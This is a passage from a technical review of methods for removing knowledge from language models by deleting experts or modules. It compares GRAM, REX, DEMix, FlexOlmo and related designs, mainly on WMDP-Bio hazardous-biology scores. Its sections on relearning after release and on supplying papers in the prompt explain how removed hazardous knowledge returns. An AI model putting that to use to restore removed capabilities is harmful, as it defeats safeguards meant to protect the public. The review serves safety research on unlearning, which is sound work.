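GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) comes from Roland and colleagues, who also ran the test in which DEMix did poorly on small domains. In GRAM, each block has a large feedforward network that processes all text and a small module for each domain that developers may want to remove. The block adds the outputs of the large network and any active modules.

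Text from a removable domain always updates that domain's module. In some randomly chosen batches, it also updates the shared parameters, which improves performance but leaves traces of the domain in them. Roland and colleagues varied how often these shared updates happened in a model trained on children's stories. The table gives compute ratios, where 1 means the model performs as well as a fully trained ordinary model. The last column shows the score on removed topics after fine-tuning on 128 text sequences from each.

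| Domain batches that update shared parameters | Other topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Separate models, filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

When every batch updates the shared parameters, deletion leaves a ratio of 0.89, and a little fine-tuning raises it to 0.97, which is nearly full recovery. This comes close to directly measuring what shared parameters retain. Every batch also updated DEMix's attention parameters, although they are a different part of the network.

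At 30%, GRAM closely matches the filtered models, but it could still have traces of the removed topics. Any traces would raise its score on those topics, while its slightly weaker general performance lowers that score, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

Roland and colleagues obtained similar results on more realistic text. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus 40 million from each of four specialised domains, including virology and cybersecurity. GRAM performed about as well as separate models trained on filtered data on the domains it kept, and about as badly on those it removed, even after fine-tuning on half a million tokens of each removed domain. Its results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the two largest sizes had only one run each.

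When a batch has no label, GRAM activates every module and updates all parameters. Roland and colleagues tested this with half the labels missing. After deletion, the average compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, which treated unlabelled domain text as general text. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. The result agrees with the SGTM and gradient routing experiments, but Alex Cloud worked on all three methods, so these aren't independent replications.

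### How REX creates removable experts

Gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM all control where a model stores knowledge as it learns. REX has to deal with knowledge that is already there. Its developers tested it on three MoE models, of which Qwen3.5-35B-A3B shows the largest effect. That model has 40 blocks, each with 256 experts plus a shared feedforward network that processes every token. The router picks eight experts per token. For biology, the procedure is as follows:

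1. Run biology text and general web text through the model, and count how often the router selects each expert on each kind of text.
2. In every block, find the eight experts whose use increases most on biology text, and copy them along with their router rows. The copies are the new experts.
3. Halve the weights of the eight originals, so that they compete less with their copies.
4. Train on 164 million tokens of biology text and 109 million tokens of general text. Biology text may update only the new experts and the router. General text updates only the original experts and the router, with the new experts switched off.
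5. Delete the new experts and their router rows, keeping a copy on file.
6. Clean up the remaining weights with RMU.

Step 2 uses the difference between the two counts because the router picks some experts often on all text. If it picks one expert for 30% of biology tokens and 28% of general tokens, the difference is only 2 points. If it picks another for 12% of biology tokens and 2% of general tokens, the difference is 10 points, so the second expert is the better candidate even though it processes fewer biology tokens.

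Two penalties during step 4 teach the router to separate the domains. One depends on $\bar z$, the average share of routing weight that goes to the new experts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} 6\,\max(0,\; 0.75 - \bar z) & \text{on biology text} \\ \max(0,\; \bar z - 0.02) & \text{on general text} \end{cases}$$

If the new experts receive 60% of the weight on biology text, the penalty is 6 × 0.15, or 0.9, and it falls to zero once they receive 75%. The other penalty, on general text, pushes the new experts' scores below those of the eight best original experts so that the router won't select them. Across the three models, the new experts' share of the weight on biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%.

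In the published settings for Qwen3.5, the learning rate for the new experts is zero, so apart from a little random noise they remain exact copies of the experts they came from. Biology text trains only the router. On this model, REX therefore copies experts that already hold some biology knowledge rather than writing new biology into the copies. It also weakens the originals and trains them on general text to try to make them forget the rest. The same is true of all three cybersecurity experiments, while the biology experiments on the other two models do train the new experts.

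REX also has no special rule for unlabelled biology during this stage. Its general text comes from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that presumably includes plenty of biology. Those pages train the original experts while the new ones are switched off, so the new experts can't absorb the biology in them. This may be one reason the original experts keep so much biology knowledge.

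### Scores before and after the clean-up

The hazardous-knowledge test is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing gives about 25%. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* reports these percentages for Qwen3.5, with MMLU as the test of general knowledge:

| Stage | WMDP-Bio with new experts | WMDP-Bio without | MMLU with new experts | MMLU without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
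| Original model | – | 83.2 | – | 82.4 |
| After relocation | 81.8 | 62.9 | 80.4 | 78.6 |
| After clean-up | 80.8 | 32.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens | 81.7 | 42.8 | 80.7 | 78.7 |

In the main reported result, removing the new experts from the cleaned model lowered its WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and its MMLU score by 2.9 points. Before the clean-up, removing the same experts lowered WMDP-Bio by only 18.9 points, to 62.9%. That is still 37.9 points above guessing, compared with 58.2 points for the original model, so by this measure about two-thirds of the knowledge remained.

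REX acknowledges that deletion alone does not remove all of the knowledge. It attributes what remains to the original experts, which lost only part of it, and to parameters that the relocation never changed, such as attention and the shared feedforward networks. It does not measure how much each holds. The shared parameters of DEMix and Branch-Train-MiX can also retain knowledge after an expert is removed.

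The clean-up lowered the score by another 30.5 points, but it probably hid much of this knowledge rather than removing it. It changed feedforward networks in only three of the 40 blocks and did not change attention in any block, so any biology knowledge stored in the other 37 blocks was still there. RMU makes the vectors leaving those three blocks meaningless on biology text, so later blocks can't make good use of their stored knowledge.

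That would also explain why putting the new experts back raises the score from 32.4% to 80.8%. The REX paper cites this increase as evidence that the experts store the hazardous knowledge. They do store some of it, but they also let biology text bypass the damaged networks, so the rest of the model works normally again. The 18.9-point drop before the clean-up is the better estimate of how much the new experts hold on their own.

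A control experiment on Intern-S2, another of the models, supports the claim that the new experts hold specific knowledge. Deleting eight random original experts from each block lowered the score from 79.4% to 78.9% on average, while deleting the eight new experts instead lowered it to 64.3%. The general knowledge score fell by about one point in both cases.

The tests of REX's separate components are less convincing. On Intern-S2, a version with gradient masking alone scored 68.4% after deletion and before the clean-up, while the full method scored 64.3%. But the full method also scored lower before deletion, at 79.4% compared with about 84.2%, so deletion lowered both scores by roughly 15 points. The extra components therefore seem to have made the model worse at biology overall, without moving more of its biology knowledge into the removable experts. Each version was trained only once,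 so small differences may be chance.

Results also varied by model and domain. On the third model, Gemma 4, deletion before the clean-up lowered the cybersecurity score by 1.5 points. The relocation in that case used only about 7 million tokens of cybersecurity text, because the available corpus was much smaller.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

The 2.9-point fall in MMLU is measured against a model that relocation and clean-up had already changed. Compared with the original Qwen3.5, the fall is 5.2 points. On the ten MMLU subjects related to biology and health, the score drops from 86.9% to 66.9%, while the average for the other subjects falls from 81.7% to 79.0%.

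A loss of 20 points on ordinary biology and health questions would matter a great deal to a medical student, but it suggests that REX removes more than the answers to one benchmark. When the clean-up was applied to the original Intern-S2 without adding or deleting experts, the model's score on hazardous knowledge fell from 83.4% to 33.3%, while its score on related subjects stayed at 85.8%. After the full REX procedure, the score on related subjects was 68.2%. A model that fails a hazardous-biology test but keeps nearly all of its general biology has probably lost access to some answers rather than the underlying knowledge.

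### Fine-tuning and the return of hazardous knowledge

REX next fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers. The life-science parts had been removed, so a model that had never learned biology could have learned very little biology from this data. The original Qwen3.5 rose only from 83.2% to 84.0%. A large rise in a treated model would therefore mean that fine-tuning had made leftover knowledge usable again.

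This happened to the unlearning baselines. On Qwen3.5, the score of the strongest baseline, RMU applied to the original model, rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, while REX's rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. REX kept about 80% of its reduction from the original score, and RMU kept about 13%.

However, REX's developers put the new experts back into the cleaned model, fine-tuned everything together, and then deleted the experts again. When they fine-tuned the cleaned model without the experts, its WMDP-Bio score rose to 63.0%. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for all three models. "Clean-up only" is RMU applied to the original model with REX's RMU settings, which differ slightly from the RMU baseline's.

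| Procedure | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Deletion only | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Clean-up only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Deletion and clean-up | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Clean-up only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deletion and clean-up, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning with the new experts back in place, then deletion | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

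Fine-tuning the Qwen3.5 model without the new experts brought its score back to 63.0%, almost the same as the 62.9% it scored before the clean-up. Intern-S2 scored 64.6% after the same fine-tuning, compared with 64.3% before the clean-up. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the clean-up on these two models, but not the effect of deletion. Gemma 4 recovered only part of what the clean-up had suppressed.

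After fine-tuning, the models whose new experts had been deleted scored about 16 points lower than those that had only gone through the clean-up. This is the best evidence that deletion does something RMU cannot. The knowledge in the deleted experts did not return, at least when the fine-tuning text was on other subjects. But on Qwen3.5, a model that scores 63% still has most of its original advantage over guessing.

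Keeping the new experts in place during fine-tuning lowered the final score by a further 10–20 points. REX attributes this to routing: text related to biology goes to the new experts, so the updates it causes are removed with them. Absorption may be a better description, since the fine-tuning data had little biology in it. With the new experts active, the model already handles such text well, so training would do little to repair the damaged networks. SGTM and GRAM also keep every part active and free to update on unlabelled text.

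### Relearning after release

The 42.8% result applies to a developer who holds the new experts, fine-tunes the whole model and deletes those experts before releasing it. Anyone who downloads the released model has to fine-tune it without them. The closest published experiment to that situation ended at 63.0%, but the released model would already have gone through instruction training, so further fine-tuning might affect it differently. The developers did not test this by fine-tuning the 42.8% model again.

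The developers also didn't test how quickly the model relearns biology when someone deliberately trains it on the subject. Shilov and colleagues ran this test on SGTM and compared the number of tokens it needed with the number needed by a model trained on filtered data. The equivalent for REX would be to fine-tune the released Qwen3.5 on biology text and record how quickly its score rises. The developers have no Qwen3.5 trained without biology to use as a baseline, but comparing the result with the RMU model's would still be informative.

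All the REX results come from one team's recent preprint, and each training run used a single random seed. WMDP-Bio measures only whether a model picks the right answer from four options, so a low score doesn't establish that the model would be useless to someone asking open-ended questions over a long conversation. This is particularly true when part of the drop in score comes from a clean-up that fine-tuning can reverse.

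## Where the cases agree and differ, and how removed knowledge comes back

The table compares the six designs. For the third column, we assume that the developer deletes the expert or the stored text and retrains nothing.

| Design | What the corpus influenced | Does deletion give the trained-without baseline? | How developers tested removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEMix | Its expert, all shared parameters and, indirectly, the other experts | No | Expert off, against a model retrained without the domain | Average removal share of about 83% |
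| Branch-Train-Merge | Its expert, plus the seed and later experts if they used the corpus | Only with a clean seed and no inheritance | Expert off, with five different seed corpora | Perplexity 55–71% higher |
| SILO | Datastore entries, but no trained parameters | Yes, after rebuilding the search index | Harry Potter novels taken out of the datastore | Perplexity up from 12.9 to 16.5 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Nearly every parameter | No | No published test | Unknown |
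| FlexOlmo | Its expert and that expert's router rows | Yes, with a clean public model and an untuned router | News expert off, scored on news writing | News score fell, other tasks hardly changed |
| REX | Potentially every parameter, through ordinary pre-training | No | Quiz on hazardous biology before and after deletion | 83.2% to 62.9% on Qwen3.5, before the clean-up |

The designs differ mainly in when text from several domains trains the same parameters. In DEMix this happens throughout training. In Branch-Train-Merge it happens during seed-model training, before the experts exist, and Branch-Train-MiX adds another round of mixed-domain training after the merge. REX starts from a model pre-trained entirely on mixed-domain text. In SILO and FlexOlmo, only public or permissively licensed text trains the parameters that everything else depends on, so their deletions can be exact.

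The results can't be ranked, because they mix perplexity with quiz scores and come from models of very different sizes. Branch-Train-MiX and REX also lack a baseline model trained without the corpus, though they are where one would be most useful. SILO and FlexOlmo hardly need a separate baseline to support the data claim, since their construction provides one. None of the five published tests compared how fast the model relearned the corpus with how fast a model trained without it learned the same material.

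After a deletion, a model may still have the knowledge from its seed model, shared parameters or another corpus. It may also infer the answer from related text or get it from the prompt.

### Knowledge already in the seed model

An expert's test score partly reflects what its seed model could already do, and deleting the expert leaves that ability in place. In Branch-Train-MiX, for example, Sukhbaatar and colleagues report that the seed, Llama-2, correctly answered 16.4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and that the Wikipedia expert answered 21.8%. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the seed scored 58.5% and the expert 57.2%. Llama-2 had very probably trained on Wikipedia already, so training the expert on 42 billion more tokens of it added little that these tests could detect, and deleting the expert can't remove much.

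A developer can check for this before training an expert by running the planned removal test on the seed. If the seed already does well, the developer will learn little about deletion from the test. FlexOlmo's news test had this problem, because the public model already scored 76.0 out of 100.

### Shared and jointly tuned parameters

DEMix, Branch-Train-MiX and REX all leave shared parameters that the removed text helped to train. Even if these parameters are useless for the domain on their own, they may still make the domain much easier to relearn.

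A toy model with two parameters shows how removed knowledge can come back. Its confidence in a medical fact is $a \times b$. The shared parameter $a$ measures how well the model recognises a drug's name, and $b$, which is in the medical expert, links the name to the drug's effect.

1. In the full model, $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, so confidence is 1.
2. The developer deletes the medical expert. With $b$ gone, confidence falls to 0.
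3. A model that never trained on the medical corpus recognises the name poorly, with $a = 0.1$, and has no link either. Its confidence is also 0, so a quiz can't tell the two models apart.
4. Someone now gives each model a new $b$, starting at 0, and trains it on the fact. If training minimises half the squared error, each step changes $b$ by the learning rate times the error times $a$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises $b$ to 0.1 in the model with the deleted expert and to 0.01 in the other.
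5. Confidence is now 1 × 0.1, or 0.1, in the first model and 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, in the second.

The numbers are invented and real models are far less tidy, but the mechanism would explain why Lee and colleagues' formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than a model that had never learned it. It also explains why a good removal share in DEMix does not settle the capability claim. In Branch-Train-Merge, SILO and untuned FlexOlmo, deleting an expert leaves no such head start in relearning, provided the seed was clean and no expert inherited from another.

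### Overlap between corpora

Another expert may have learned the same thing from its own corpus. The published scores of individual experts give a rough idea of how often this happens. For each test, one can ask how much of the matching expert's improvement over the seed another expert achieves without the matching corpus:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{\text{other expert} - \text{seed}}{\text{matching expert} - \text{seed}}$$

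In Shi and colleagues' programming tests, the public model scores 1.1, the maths expert 15.8 and the code expert 21.0. Training on maths alone therefore produces 74% of the gain from training on code, since (15.8 − 1.1)/(21.0 − 1.1) = 0.74. The pattern is similar for the Branch-Train-MiX experts on HumanEval, where the seed model scores 12.8, the maths expert 25.0 and the code expert 31.7. The share there is (25.0 − 12.8)/(31.7 − 12.8), or 65%.

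The table shows the same calculation for other tests, using the best-scoring expert from outside the domain. MBPP is another set of short programming problems, and MATH consists of competition problems.

| Experts and test | Seed | Matching expert | Best other expert | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo, programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 15.8 (maths) | 74% |
| FlexOlmo, maths | 8.2 | 53.1 | 13.6 (educational text) | 12% |
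| FlexOlmo, poem writing | 47.8 | 67.5 | 51.8 (educational text) | 20% |
| FlexOlmo, scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 51.7 (educational text) | 92% |
| Branch-Train-MiX, HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.7 | 25.0 (maths) | 65% |
| Branch-Train-MiX, MBPP | 20.8 | 40.2 | 33.6 (maths) | 66% |
| Branch-Train-MiX, MATH | 2.5 | 18.8 | 4.0 (code) | 9% |

These scores come from standalone experts, each a complete model tested by itself, not from a merged model with its code expert deleted. In a merged model, the maths expert would do only part of the computation and might program worse, or the router might not choose it for code at all. A standalone expert has also forgotten things that the rest of a merged model could supply. The closest evidence from a merged model is a version of Branch-Train-MiX that still programmed better than the seed model even though its router ignored the code expert.

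Training on maths seems to help with code more than training on code helps with maths. FlexOlmo's code expert scores 6.0 on maths, below the public model's 8.2, and the code expert in Branch-Train-MiX scores 12.0 on grade-school maths, below its seed model's 14.7. Deleting the maths expert therefore probably removes most of the maths ability, but deleting the code expert may leave a model that can still program fairly well.

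Sukhbaatar and colleagues attribute the maths expert's programming ability to a close relation between the two domains. This could mean that the expert learned from code in the maths corpus, which did contain some, or that practice in step-by-step calculation helps with programming even if the model never reads any code. A developer could address the first by finding and removing the programs in the maths corpus, but that wouldn't address the second. Training a maths expert on a corpus with all the code removed would distinguish the two explanations, which the standalone scores can't do.

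The 92% for scientific literature deserves less weight because the total gain from academic papers was only 3.9 points. A one-point difference in either score would change that percentage a lot.

The overlap is a problem mainly for a developer who deletes a code expert to stop the model from writing malicious software, not for one whose licence for the code has expired.

### Inference from scattered text

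Even if no remaining document states a fact, several documents together may imply it. Suppose the developer has removed every text stating that landlords must return deposits within thirty days. The news corpus still has dozens of stories about tenants, in which those who sued after 31, 35 or 40 days won and one who sued after 28 days lost. A reader could work out the limit from these stories, and perhaps a model could too.

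Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a language model on text that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning. In another, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

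The demonstration used small, purpose-built datasets with many clues that all pointed the same way. It shows that removing explicit statements of a fact does not always keep a model from learning it, but it does not show how often a model recovers a real fact from ordinary text.

Later experiments with filtered training data offer some indirect evidence that the effect is modest in small models. When Shilov and colleagues filtered out medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well as biology, their model needed only about 8% more text to relearn biology than when they filtered out biology alone. Training on the neighbouring subjects had therefore helped the model only slightly. Larger models may do better, and so may models that reason in writing before they answer, since they can combine the clues one at a time.

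Separate experts might make this kind of inference harder. Treutlein and colleagues trained all the clues into the same parameters. In FlexOlmo, different owners' clues go into separate experts that are never trained together, so the model would have to combine the clues while answering. There seems to be no published test of whether it can.

### Models that never trained on the text

Exact removal gives, by definition, a model that never trained on the removed text. A model whose developers left the text out from the start therefore shows the most that any deletion method can achieve. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They left out biology that could help someone make a weapon, and measured knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, the same quiz that REX uses.

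Their filter worked in up to two stages:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from scientific papers on the subject, giving a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them.
2. In the stricter version, the filter discarded every flagged document, which was 8.4% of those in the main training corpus. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of training and let the harmless ones back in.

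The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge in two formats, after dropping unsuitable questions. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all four answers. In the completion format, the model scores each answer separately, and its choice is the one with the highest probability, adjusted for length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score about 25% in either format.

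| Training data | Multiple choice | Completion | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Stricter filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Milder filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

General knowledge, measured by MMLU, hardly changed. The filtered models scored close to guessing in the completion format, but in the multiple-choice format they kept between half and three-fifths of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, although they had trained on very little of the relevant text. A model that has lost an expert could score 35% on a multiple-choice test and still match a baseline trained without that knowledge. Comparing its score with the 25% expected from guessing would then wrongly suggest that the removal was incomplete.

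Some of the remaining lead may come from clues in the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full quiz. They then dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but milder clues may remain. Such clues also affect how to read REX's results. After deletion alone, Qwen3.5 kept about two-thirds of its original lead over guessing, which scores 25%, but about 45% of its lead over the longest-answer score of 46%. Neither figure is quite right, because nobody knows how much the model relies on answer length.

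#### Relearning

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning each model for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the papers the quiz questions came from. The team's shorter account, *Deep Ignorance*, published by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the work, reports that every model improved but the filtered ones stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one.

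The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal vectors on unwanted subjects. Before fine-tuning, circuit breaking looked better than filtering on the multiple-choice quiz. After a little fine-tuning on the biology papers, the circuit-broken model did as well as the unfiltered one again. It also recovered after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which didn't help the filtered models.

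This contrast supports treating the rebound in REX's biology scores, after fine-tuning on other subjects, as a sign of leftover knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 305 million tokens is a high barrier, because anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. They think good data would be harder to get, since producing the WMDP datasets and quizzes reportedly cost over $200,000. Their models also performed well below other open models of the same size. The blocklist came from the same collection of papers as the quiz, so a developer filtering a less thoroughly documented subject would probably miss more.

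#### Text in the prompt

Filtering made little difference once the model could read the answer. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the filtered and unfiltered models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

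This is unsurprising because the filtered models had kept their general reading ability, but it limits how much protection deleting an expert can give. A user can paste a withdrawn article into the prompt, and a system with web search may find it on its own. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the text could also read it without the model's help, so the extra danger may be small. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts, but none of the defences the researchers tested withstood the abstracts and fine-tuning together.

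#### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of content than others. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful material. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that specialist facts come from few documents and have to be exactly right, whereas a model can be abusive without precise knowledge. If so, deleting an expert trained on toxic posts would be less dependable than deleting one trained on virology papers, even if both deletions were exact. This hypothesis fits a handful of experiments, but nobody has tested it on domain experts.

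### What a removal test needs

None of the published tests covers all the ways in which knowledge can survive a deletion. For a law expert, a test that did could run as follows:

1. Write 1,000 fictional rulings and add each to the law corpus in several wordings.
2. Train the system twice, once with the law corpus and once without it.
3. Delete the law expert from the first system.
4. Ask both systems about the fictional rulings and about real facts found only in the law corpus. Then give them ordinary legal tasks and some tests on unrelated subjects.
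5. Give both systems the openings of withdrawn opinions and count how many they continue almost word for word.
6. Fine-tune both on general text, then on legal text, and compare how fast each improves on law.

The second system is the trained-without baseline, and every other result depends on it. Fully retraining a large model may cost too much, but a pair of smaller models would still show whether the design works.

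Fictional rulings help to locate a leak because they are absent from the seed's training data and from every corpus except the law corpus, and they can't be inferred from related text. If the system still answers questions about them correctly after the deletion, the knowledge must be in remaining parameters that were trained on the law corpus. The developer should first confirm that the full system can answer the questions, since a model often fails to learn something it has read only once or twice. The test also needs many questions. With 100 four-option questions, guessing typically gives a score about four points above or below 25%, which is enough to hide a small leak. With 1,000 questions, the typical error is a little over one point.

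Real facts and legal tasks are still necessary, because fictional rulings can't reveal overlap with the seed or with other corpora. A score that stays high in both systems suggests such overlap, while a higher score in the system whose expert was deleted suggests that traces of the corpus remain there.

Tests on unrelated subjects guard against a different mistake, which is to credit a method with removing specific knowledge when it has broken the whole model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* reports such a case with gradient ascent, a baseline that trains a model to predict the unwanted text as badly as possible. On Qwen3.5, it lowered the hazardous-biology score to exactly 25.0%, but it also lowered MMLU from 82.4% to 28.1% and grade-school maths to zero.

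Extraction needs a separate test, because average scores can hide word-for-word reproduction. The baseline matters here too, since even FlexOlmo's public model reproduced a few of the maths documents. Only an extraction rate above the baseline would suggest that the deletion was incomplete.

Fine-tuning can reverse the ranking of knowledge-removal methods. The REX experiments on Gemma 4 included another baseline, gradient difference, which also trains on general text to protect the model's other abilities. It lowered the hazardous-biology score to 28.6%, better than REX's 33.6%. After the same fine-tuning on instructions, the score rose to 77.4% for the gradient difference model and 41.3% for REX. The REX paper therefore recommends comparing models as the developer delivers them. That is sensible, but people continue to fine-tune open models after delivery, so the test should include another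 round of fine-tuning.

In relearning tests, a rising multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model is recovering facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false, hoping to make the models more resistant. Scores on multiple-choice questions often rose instead. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text had made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. Open-ended questions would be a better measure of recovered knowledge.

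A system could pass all of this and still produce what the developer wanted to prevent. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues argue that removing information from a model's parameters doesn't guarantee that it will be suppressed in the model's outputs. In one of their examples, a model that has lost every picture of Spider-Man might still generate a recognisable version of him by combining what it has learned about masks, webs and red-and-blue costumes. A developer who has promised that certain material will not appear has to test the finished product with its search tools and attached documents switched on, and will probably also need to filter the outputs.
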